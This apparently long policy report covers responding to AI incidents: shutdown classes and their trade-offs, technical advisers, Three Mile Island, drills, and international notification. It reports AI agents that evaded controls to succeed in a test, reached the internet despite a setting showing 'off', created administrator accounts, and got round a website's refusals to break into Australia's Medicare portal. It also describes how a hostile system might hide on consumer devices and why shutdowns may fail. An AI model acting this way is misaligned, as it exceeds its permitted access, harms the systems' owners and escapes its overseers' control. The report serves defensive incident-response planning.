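| 0: at most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using another AI against it | Automatic kill switches, human approval at checkpoints |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting networks, denying computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks |
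| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage | Shutdowns in many countries at once, cutting links across borders |

Gruetzemacher accepts that the response at Class 2 would itself be a catastrophe, probably harming billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. He would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control over the world's future, and would require extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level.

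After containing the threat, responders have to remove it before they restore anything. Gruetzemacher imagines a hostile system that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when governments relax their restrictions.

The July attack would fall in Class 0, the lowest on this scale. One of Gruetzemacher's examples of that class is an agent in a data centre that spreads malicious software through unknown flaws until somebody detects it and shuts it down. Whether the July attack was hostile or accidental is less clear. The agents evaded controls on purpose, but mostly to do well in a test, and Hugging Face could not see their motives. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not yet explain how to tell the two kinds apart.

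Responders who can't tell whether a failure is an accident or the system is hostile can disconnect it as they would in an accident, then reconnect it as cautiously as they would a hostile system. Restarting slowly after an accident loses some time, but restarting a hostile system quickly gives it another chance, as happened when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

Before moving up to a more drastic class of measures, officials should compare the damage the measures would cause with the further harm they are likely to prevent. Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures becomes justified once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measures themselves would cause. That rule counts harm that has already happened, which no shutdown can undo. Drastic action may be justified against an attack that has done only $1 million of damage if the total is doubling every hour,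 but an attack that has ended requires repairs, even if it did $10 billion of damage.

### The case against drastic shutdowns

A drastic shutdown often fails that comparison when the people ordering it can't tell whether it will work. Suppose that shutting down a region's networks would cause a loss of 300 units and might prevent a loss of 1,000. Officials think it 60% likely that a hostile system is spreading, and give the shutdown a 40% chance of stopping it if so. The expected benefit is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 240 units, which is less than the certain loss of 300.

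Responders have reason to doubt that a shutdown would work. Gruetzemacher notes that Class 1 measures rely on the system needing infrastructure that the authorities can find and control. A capable adversary might have avoided that dependence by spreading to ordinary consumer devices. He also cites work by the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer, who considers a complete shutdown of the global internet particularly difficult. If the shutdown were only partial, the system could move to the parts still online.

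A network shutdown also disables the response. Hospitals lose the means to coordinate, and the developer may lose the connection it could have used to stop the model. Officials then have trouble judging whether to end the shutdown, because an AI system that shows no activity may only be dormant.

Suppose now that the developer tells the officials that the model is running in only two data centres. Their confidence that a shutdown would stop it rises from 40% to 90%, and the expected benefit rises to 540 units, well above the cost. But they no longer need to shut down the region, because cutting off those two data centres might work just as well and cost 5 units. Information that makes a drastic measure look effective often also helps responders find a less costly one.

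The main reply is that waiting for such a fact could be fatal. If the possible loss is human extinction, even a small chance of preventing it outweighs almost any harm from acting. The arithmetic is right, but it makes the decision depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. An official who can't tell a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance could use this argument to justify a shutdown after any alarming phone call, and a mistaken shutdown might kill a great many people. Gruetzemacher's demand for very high confidence is a sensible guard against this.

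He weakens it in a footnote. Because such confidence may not come quickly, he suggests that infrastructure operators may need protocols for shutting down by default if nobody can reach them with other orders. Disconnecting by default is reasonable for a single data centre but dangerous for a power grid, because storms and ordinary faults also cut communications, and operators could then deliberately black out more of the grid during an accidental blackout.

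Gruetzemacher's proposals for reducing the harm from a shutdown are more convincing. If stored food, backup power and medical supplies reduced the harm in the example from 300 units to 100, the shutdown would be worth ordering at the original odds. Those preparations would also be useful in a storm or a war. He counts it as an advantage that they would make leaders more willing to act, which it would be if the leaders were right about the threat.

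Congress is considering a more targeted approach. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the attack as an example of the danger. Their bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models. This would give the switch to the people most likely to know what it will do. But Constellation Research points out that people have to see what the agents are doing before they know they need a kill switch. In July, OpenAI could have stopped its test but did not know it needed to.

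## Technical advisers and joint exercises

Responders who reach the right person at the developer may still not understand the answer. For example, the developer may tell an emergency manager that "the agents persist through a shared artefact store" when she needs to know whether to send a night crew to the pumping station. A technical adviser can explain to the person in command how the system works and what the answer means for that decision, but does not make the decision.

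### Where the adviser sits

American emergency services use a standard structure called the Incident Command System. An incident commander, or a small group from the agencies with legal responsibility, sets the objectives. Section chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance. Three officers responsible for public information, safety, and liaison with other organisations report directly to the commander.

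The national rules let a commander place a technical specialist anywhere in this structure. Many specialists join the planning section, which gathers information and drafts the next plan. A commander who needs constant advice can appoint the specialist as a command adviser. Command advisers have no authority to direct anyone, but the safety officer can stop an unsafe act immediately, so an adviser on AI who sees somebody about to reconnect an infected machine should tell both the safety officer and the commander.

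The adviser decides how confident to be and when to admit that nobody knows. The commander can test that judgement with a few standard questions. In this example, Fieldwork is changing pump timetables at several utilities, and the state emergency office is coordinating the response.

| Commander's question | Unhelpful answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if we wait an hour? | "The agents may escalate." | "One more district could lose pressure. It has no hospital." |
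| Will disconnecting the gateways work? | "It should." | "Probably, at nine utilities. The other two have a second connection that nobody has checked." |
| What would change your mind? | "More data." | "A timetable change at a utility that has already disconnected." |
| Who disagrees with you? | "Halden is being cautious." | "Halden blames a faulty update. Its update log would settle that, and we have asked for it." |

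The developer should also send a liaison who can explain the model and commit the company to actions such as suspending all agents. After an oil spill, the company responsible often joins the command group itself because it has equipment and staff that the response needs, but a federal official keeps the final say. A similar arrangement would suit an AI failure when only the developer can stop the model.

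The liaison needs an independent counterpart because the developer may face lawsuits and even an honest liaison can only repeat what colleagues have said. In July, OpenAI announced too soon that it had deactivated its research model. Before a commander relied on that announcement, an independent adviser could have asked how the company had searched for other versions.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. The presidential commission that investigated it, under John Kemeny, found that the operators had misunderstood their instruments. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but a control panel light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency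 supply.

Over 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two and a half hours behind. Later that morning, technicians measured core temperatures above 2,000°F. The station manager distrusted these readings because others in the same set were very low.

People outside the plant knew even less. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor first told reporters that everything was under control. That afternoon, he said the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe.

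The worst confusion came two days later. At the headquarters of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an official estimated that a suspected leak could expose people off the site to 1,200 millirem of radiation an hour. Moments later, staff there heard that the plant had measured exactly 1,200. His colleagues took this as confirmation and advised the state to evacuate people up to ten miles downwind. But a helicopter had taken the reading directly above the plant's stack, where the gas had not yet spread out.

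The state's own radiation experts thought an evacuation was unnecessary, but they struggled to get through on jammed phone lines. The NRC's chairman then told the governor that nobody needed to evacuate. The governor advised people within ten miles to stay indoors, and about two hours later he advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. An estimated 144,000 people left the area, according to a later survey.

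That afternoon, Harold Denton of the NRC arrived at the plant as President Carter's representative. The governor now had one technical adviser who could question the plant's staff in person. Even so, on Saturday evening a news agency quoted NRC sources in Washington as saying that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode within days. Denton said there was no immediate danger. The NRC's experts argued until Sunday, when they found that the fear was based on a mistaken calculation. The commission criticised the NRC for making no effort to tell the public about the error, and concluded that the accident's main effect on health was mental stress.

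The NRC had plenty of experts, but it lacked someone to ask, before the advice went out, where the plant had taken the reading, and a way to settle disagreements before they reached the public. A technical adviser in an AI incident should likewise ask what any alarming figure measures. For example, "forty compromised accounts" may mean accounts that agents entered or accounts whose passwords they only held.

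### Would a live feed help?

The NRC later required plants to report emergencies to a single contact, its operations centre, which is staffed day and night. A plant must first alert state and local authorities, then call the centre within an hour of declaring the emergency, and keep the line open if the NRC asks.

Since the early 1990s, the rules have also required a direct data link to the NRC. Within an hour of declaring an alert or anything more serious, the plant must start sending readings automatically, at least once a minute. They cover the core, the cooling system, the containment building, radiation and the weather. The NRC keeps a description of each measurement, including its units and range, to help engineers in Washington interpret the readings. The plant must report any changes that affect these descriptions.

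An AI developer could send a cyber agency a similar feed. The table covers what six possible items in that feed would have shown during OpenAI's July tests.

| Item in the feed | What it would have shown | Could an outsider have understood it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running | More than a thousand | Partly. A harmless test can also use that many. |
| Setting for direct internet access | "Off" | Yes, but it would have misled them |
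| Traffic leaving the company's network | Connections through an internal software service | Only with a list of that service's normal connections |
| Administrator accounts created by agents | 22 by the time OpenAI removed them | Yes. The right number is zero. |
| Alerts from monitoring tools | Several, including the one on 27 June | Only with the usual number for comparison |
| The agents' written reasoning | Billions of words | No |

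The second row has the same fault as the light at Three Mile Island. It would have shown what OpenAI had told the system to do, while the agents were reaching the internet by another route. Developers should therefore measure results, such as traffic that has left the network.

Raw activity logs are also hard to read. On 11 July, Hugging Face's log had a new entry every 11 seconds on average, too fast for an official watching it live to pick out the few entries that mattered.

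A nuclear plant's data link also starts only after the operator declares an alert. OpenAI saw no emergency on 27 June, so a feed under the same rule would have sent nothing until the damage was done. A continuous feed would avoid that problem but would expose commercial secrets every day and give thieves another target.

It would be worth giving outside responders a short feed of measures that each have a known safe value. For example, if the number of unauthorised administrator accounts rises above zero, the duty officer can phone the developer without interpreting anything. The AI system's reasoning and transcripts should stay with people who have the tools and context to read them.

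### Who could advise now

The obvious American candidate for technical adviser is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre within NIST. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute. Neither is a regulator. Both have tested developers' models before release, so some of their staff already know how these systems behave, but knowledge of released models may not help much when an internal prototype fails.

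The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed in 2026 that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Its earlier plan paired the same budget with a staff of 184, but it now says that a coordinated response to automated AI research would probably need much more money. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50 million to $100 million.

IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, and to place its own staff inside AI companies. The direct line would stop advice from being lost before it reached senior officials. Staff inside the companies would address the weakness of the experts in Washington in 1979, who were far from the plant and misread its data. But IFP also wants CAISI to sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise computing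 power for safety research. Staff who manage those contracts should not judge the same company's account in an emergency.

The proposal mainly concerns the risks of AI systems that carry out AI research. It does not set up an emergency rota, though one would need few people. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about six after allowing for leave and training. Three posts, for cyberattacks, biology and model behaviour, would need about 18 people, about a tenth of the 184.

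Outside experts could fill some of the gaps if the authorities vet them in advance. Researchers at METR and Redwood have studied the July agents more closely than almost anyone else outside OpenAI. Embedded evaluators may know a developer's current systems even better, but their confidentiality terms could stop them from talking to a commander, so their contracts should include an exception for emergencies. A specialist from a rival developer would also be useful, as long as the commander knows about the conflict of interest and keeps trade secrets out of the conversation.

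### CISA's exercises with industry

The US cyber agency CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis without touching real systems. According to CISA, the first lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, to work on a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

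CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the exercises looked for opportunities to share information and weaknesses in response plans, and examined how companies respond to a multistage AI incident. The second exercise tested a draft playbook for working together and included AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were introducing AI into their own operations.

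Testing a draft with the people who will use it is a sound method, and CISA published the final playbook in January 2025. But CISA's summary of the exercise series contains no performance figures, such as how long companies took to answer questions or how many they could not answer. The exercises helped produce a plan, but outsiders cannot tell from the summary how well it would work in an overnight emergency.

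### RAND's crisis games

RAND has published more about what its players did. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game in which players acted as cabinet-level officials advising the US president.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

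During the first turn, the players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected cause | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to deter China elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI system | Cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks |

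The government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so the players looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen critical infrastructure and military communications against attack, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

This resembles what Hugging Face did in July, when it shut out an attacker it could not identify. But "no-regret" is a little optimistic, because the players also said they did not know what side effects their emergency measures would have. Isolating a data centre, for example, could cut off a hospital that depends on it. An adviser should find out who uses the data centre before a commander puts it on that list.

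Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also made the players more aggressive, and they leaned towards preventive measures even if these would be disruptive. A developer might therefore prevent an overreaction by explaining that it has stopped all the agents and how it checked, as long as somebody independent can confirm this.

All four groups doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale, and wanted to know which ones it could shut down selectively. They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly. Many players pointed out that private companies employ most of the people who could do this analysis, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the system's behaviour.

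Games like this are good at revealing questions that nobody has prepared for, but they cannot show whether the answers would work. The organisers announced the cause at the start of the second turn, so the players never had to find it. The players discussed partnerships with AI companies but did not have to contact one. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the other 33 were analysts. The report lists no developer staff among them.

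Four runs are also too few to show how often officials would react in a certain way. If only 47% of all similar groups would raise a particular concern, four groups chosen at random would still all raise it about one time in 20. RAND did not choose its groups at random, and it made small changes to the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues suggest that future exercises could give players tools such as rapid attribution, which would show whether the tools change their decisions.

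The requests were different in another scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities that would help. A team that has practised only for cyberattacks may have the wrong adviser on call when an AI system helps someone make a pathogen.

Some of the lessons are inexpensive to apply. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research. It suggests that large developers maintain formal routes for escalating problems, and that smaller organisations using AI name a responsible executive, list their AI systems and write down how a person can override the important ones. A drill can check each of these measures in an afternoon.

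### What the international assessment counts

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for AI risks. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and most of the writing team came from Chinese institutions. Three of the assessment's criteria concern exercises and what countries learn from them.

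| Criterion | How it affects the grade |
|---|---|
| The country has held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024 | It counts towards the top two grades for incident response, but handling a real AI incident counts instead |
| Reviews, investigation reports or improvements have followed incidents | The top grade for incident response requires this |
| The country has joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024 | The top two grades for cross-border cooperation require this |

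About 40% of the countries reached one of the top two grades for incident response. For cross-border notices, case sharing and joint exercises, the share was below 30%, or at most seven countries.

In the assessment, a law that requires drills earns no credit for a drill until there is a record of one. This is sensible, because a rule doesn't prove that anyone followed it. But each criterion has a yes-or-no answer based on public documents, so an informal discussion could count the same as a full rehearsal, and a country that keeps its drills secret may get a "no".

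### A checklist for judging a drill

To measure how well a drill went, organisers need a hidden script with the true answers. The targets below are suggested starting points for a service like Fieldwork, not an industry standard.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a competent person | Minutes from the first call until someone who can both explain the system and suspend it is on the line | 15 minutes |
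| Time to the first protective step | Minutes from the first alarm until a responder limits the harm | 30 minutes |
| Questions answered | Share of responders' questions that get an answer within 30 minutes | 80% |
| Correct answers | Share of those answers that match the script | 95% |
| Honest gaps | Share of unanswered questions for which the developer gives a time for the next update | 100% |
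| Translation | The commander writes down what the adviser said, and the organisers compare it with the script | No error that would change a decision |
| Corrections | Minutes until everyone who received a wrong statement has the right one | 30 minutes |
| Reserve channel | The organisers block email and office telephones | Contact within 15 minutes |
| Repairs since the last drill | Share of promised fixes that somebody has completed and tested | 100% |

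Suppose Halden and the utilities hold an unannounced drill at 03:00 on a Sunday. Halden's duty lead picks up after four minutes and can suspend Fieldwork, but cannot explain how the agents are getting in. An engineer who can explain it joins after 31 minutes. The first measure is therefore 31 minutes, so Halden misses the target.

The responders ask 20 questions and Halden answers 16 in time, which meets the 80% target. But four of the 16 answers are wrong, so 75% are correct. At the next drill, Halden answers 13 questions, all correctly, and promises an update at 04:00 on the other seven. The share answered falls to 65%, but the responders are safer because they no longer act on four false statements. Organisers who reported only the share answered would conclude that Halden had got worse.

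Full drills are expensive, so the organisers will also rely on test calls, and they need to make a fair number of them. If 22% of calls to Halden's duty line failed, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that every monthly test call in a year would succeed. With weekly calls, the chance would be about the same if only 6% of calls failed.

The script should include a misleading instrument and a disagreement, since both did serious harm at Three Mile Island. For example, the control-room screen could show Fieldwork as disconnected while an agent keeps working through the maintenance account. Halden's liaison would believe the screen, while the independent adviser would have a gateway log that contradicts it. The organisers can time how long the commander takes to learn that the liaison and the adviser disagree, and see whether she tells the public that the danger is over before anyone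 has checked.

After a joint exercise, someone other than the developer should write the review and give each repair an owner and a due date. Zhang and colleagues report that China's guidelines for generative AI services ask companies to assess their own response after an emergency. That is a useful start, but a company reviewing its own exercise may overlook the questions it failed to answer, so the responders who asked those questions should keep the list of them.

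## Notifying governments abroad

The contacts and drills described so far depend on the developer and the responders knowing each other. But an AI agent can reach a public agency that is on another continent and has no arrangement with the agent's developer. One of OpenAI's agents did this in Australia in June 2026, and the Australian government heard about it almost three months later.

### The Medicare statistics portal

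Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, ran a public website with statistics on Medicare spending. OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it look up answers to questions about Australia, according to a company statement in Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*. The site repeatedly refused the model's requests, and the model found a way around the refusals.

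Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The table combines its account with the dates in Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
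| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing past training and test runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 Australian time | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | They start testing whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it and inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and intelligence agency |
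| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all heard |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

Stone counts 54 days before OpenAI noticed and another 30 days before it told anyone in Australia. The total of 84 days mixes American and Australian dates, and the actual interval was just under 83 days. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period.

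Australian officials then took nine more days to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI's choice of inbox explains part of that delay, but Services Australia took 35 and a half hours to find the email in an inbox it checked daily, and did not start testing the flaw until after the weekend.

The email contained much of what a first warning needs. OpenAI's security team said that a model had run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to get back in. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

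Australian officials still had to find out whether the flaw was real, whether the agent had got beyond the portal, and which other government systems it had reached. OpenAI could describe what its agent had done, but only the Australians could examine their own servers.

The agent obtained non-public files. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said they contained aggregated medical statistics and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that the information later became public.

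People feared that the agent had also read individual patients' records, but neither OpenAI nor the government has reported any evidence of that. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese said only that "at this stage" nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information, and that there was no evidence of a wider break-in to the agency's network. Marles said the same day, without qualification, that it had accessed no individual's data. Albanese's wording was the better model because the forensic investigation had only just begun.

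### What OpenAI conceded, and what has followed

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him saying the company's response "was not good enough". OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Kwon said it had learned that it is better to give people partial information, and to make sure several parts of the government receive it.

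He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. This concession matters most because it means the government depended on the company to learn of the break-in at all.

There is some evidence that OpenAI now notifies governments faster. Kwon told the committee that new real-time monitoring had let the company notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). In that intrusion, an agent had entered a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

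The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee recommended that Australia place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, and let companies train new models in the country only if they give its security agencies early access to them.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only recommends that officials consider time-bound reporting, and sets no rule or start date. Some headlines nevertheless announced that companies would now have to report incidents immediately. The government has separately announced a regulator that could penalise developers for failing to notify it rapidly,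 according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and plans to legislate in 2027. It has not published the full review. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* reports that the government has switched the portal off for good and is moving the public data to another site.

Press accounts differ on whether the break-in was a crime. Arab 48 says this is unclear, while Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. The Head Topics article also reports that the federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A government that wants the legal question answered may therefore have to make a formal report itself.

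### Notices to other governments

OpenAI has warned "dozens" of governments that its agents may have interfered with their systems, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the BBC. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Both figures count those notified, whether or not a break-in succeeded.

Reports differ even on the number of Australian government websites involved. Head Topics gives three, Infobae at least four, and Information Age at least five, including state sites. Some of these figures may come from different stages of OpenAI's review, which was ongoing. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, so further notices are likely.

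Two days after Albanese's announcement, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that OpenAI's agents had interacted with several US federal websites in unexpected ways. Stone calls these interactions attempted intrusions, and cites a page by the AI research group Transluce for attempts at other sites. An agency that receives a notice needs to know which description is right, because "interacted with" could mean anything from reading a public page too often to running code on a server. A notice should therefore list attempts and successes separately.

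### Which office hears first

OpenAI had some reason to write to Services Australia, which could repair the website or switch it off. But the Australian Signals Directorate, which was better placed to judge the wider danger and check other agencies, heard five days later. A developer should contact the affected agency and the national cyber agency at the same time, and phone if nobody confirms receipt within an hour or two.

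The company already had contacts in Canberra. Stone notes that it had hired a firm with four registered lobbyists, and that its representatives were used to arranging announcements with ministers' offices. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Altman may not have known about the break-in, and the security team may not have known whom to call. A developer can easily solve this by giving its security staff the phone numbers its government relations staff already use. The case also supports Grundy and Sadler's advice that Australian officials and AI developers should meet before a crisis.

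The two sides should also agree on when to go public. In the released messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

Whether the developer's home government should be told first is harder to decide. The US government could vouch for an American company's warning and pass it on through secure channels. But it might withhold the warning for diplomatic reasons, and going through another office adds delay. OpenAI contacted Services Australia directly. Albanese had met President Trump the day before his announcement and declined to say whether he had raised the matter, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*. Telling both governments at once avoids most of this problem, and the affected country can still ask the US government for help.

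### Which law applies, and who pays

Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that in Australia, companies can currently decide whether to disclose AI incidents. American state laws on frontier models don't fill this gap because they direct reports to state offices. The Australian government would receive those reports only if someone in those offices passed them on.

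Australia's planned rules would apply to companies that want to operate advanced AI in the country. This gives the government leverage over OpenAI, which has staff and customers there. But the June agent was an internal model on a test, so a law limited to products on the Australian market would not have covered it. The duty would have to apply to any agent that enters an Australian system, wherever the developer runs it. Even then, a developer with no business in Australia could ignore a fine unless its home government helped to collect it.

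Nobody seems to know what the investigation cost. Stone asked how much staff time it had taken, whether the government had needed outside help and what other work had to wait, but got no figures. He argues that taxpayers may be subsidising a company's research, and that claims about AI's productivity should take this into account.

Kwon's evidence to the committee suggests a partial reply. He said that the break-in was not very sophisticated and that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. A criminal could have used the same flaw, so Services Australia would have had to repair it anyway. But the cost of finding out what OpenAI's agent did would not exist without the agent, so a fair division would charge the developer for that part. Agencies would need to record their hours from the first day, and Stone's unanswered questions suggest they did not.

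### When an incident needs an international response

Most incidents don't require several governments to act together. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for recognising those that do, and sorts incidents into three classes. "Escalate" means countries must coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

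The study did not include the Medicare break-in, but the table applies its criteria to that case.

| Criterion | The Medicare break-in |
|---|---|
| Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? | No |
| Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate immediately. | It depends on the meaning of "lose control" |
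| Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together. | Probably, since agents entered other sites during similar work |
| Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm? | No |
| Does containing it require more than one country? | To some extent. OpenAI had the transcripts and Australia had the server. |
| Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries? | None that anyone has found |
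| Was it a near miss that exposed a danger to others? | Yes |

On this reading, the break-in warranted at least an alert. It required immediate escalation if an agent that hacks a foreign government against its developer's wishes counts as a loss of control.

The immediate triggers do not require proof of harm. Gomez and colleagues argue that this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may see its model help someone make a pathogen, but not what that person does next. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

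The researchers tried their criteria on ten incidents. They classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. However, the researchers were applying their own criteria, and no independent panel judged which classifications were correct. The exercise therefore shows where the criteria are hard to use, but not how often they would be right.

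Some of the difficulties come from missing definitions. One of the ten cases involved an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy, but it produced only an alert even though loss of control is an immediate trigger. Gomez and Machado's plainer account of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, lists loss of control among the areas that still lack good definitions. Other difficulties come from severity scales. A wave of sexual deepfakes and a case of psychological harm from chatbots each scored three out of five in several categories, but the scale offered no way to add these scores together.

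Both cases reached the "escalate" class only because the researchers assessed many small events as one. European rules already require banks to group computer failures that share a cause. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations show why grouping incidents would be useful for AI. Each intrusion might look minor to the agency concerned, but a government that saw them together would ask what was wrong with the company's tests.

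The other gap is the lack of comparable records from all developers, which are needed to spot a pattern across several of them. Some state influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. The Medicare case shows a simpler problem, which is that a trigger based on a log can't work until someone reads the log.

Harms without a clear beginning need a different approach. If a chatbot constantly harms a small share of its users, a rule based on the presence of harm would either trigger every day or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. For AI, the signal would be an unusual change in the rate or severity of harm. Developers would first have to agree on what to count.

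### Agreements and hotlines prepared in advance

The British think tank Chatham House argues that governments should draft agreements before a crisis, because they won't have time to negotiate from scratch once it begins. Each draft would specify the main obligations and how to carry them out. Governments could use whichever parts suited the emergency, and existing bodies would enforce them where possible.

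Chatham House's example is a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants. The draft existed for years before countries adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment. This shows that a prepared text can be useful when political opinion shifts. It is weaker evidence that one would help in an emergency, since the refrigerants did their damage over decades, while an AI agent can move between countries in minutes.

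Chatham House's other proposals fit the Medicare case better. It wants companies to expand their emergency channels with governments, and it wants allied countries' AI safety institutes to form joint teams of experts who can respond quickly. The institutes are a sensible choice because several already work with developers. But Australia's institute was among the last to hear in September, so a developer's contact list should include the institute as well as the cyber agency.

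It also recommends private lines between political leaders, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The announcement does not show that either side has used the channel. Regular test messages would be the easiest way to find out whether it works.

A channel for sharing technical information between governments could be most valuable when one country suspects the other of an attack. In RAND's crisis game, players who blamed China for an attack by rogue AI agents were ready to treat it as an act of war. Logs they could check might do more than a call from Beijing to persuade them that China was not responsible. The channel would be much less useful if the developer had not told its own government about the failure, because neither government would have anything to send.

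### The nuclear notification convention

Nuclear accidents have raised the same problem. The reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. The negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in 1985. This precedent supports Chatham House's case for preparing texts early.

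The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. It must then send the details below as they become available and keep them up to date. Each member names a contact point available at any hour.

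| What the state must send | Equivalent for an AI failure |
|---|---|
| The time, place and nature of the accident | When the agents acted, and which systems they reached |
| The facility or activity involved | The model, and the test or service it was running in |
| The known or assumed cause, and what is likely to happen next | How the agents got out, and what they may try next |
| The amount and type of material released | How many agents are running, and which credentials they hold |
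| Weather and water conditions | The network connections they could use to spread |
| Radiation measurements | Logs and alerts from the affected systems |
| Protective measures, taken or planned | What the developer has shut down, and what others should disconnect |

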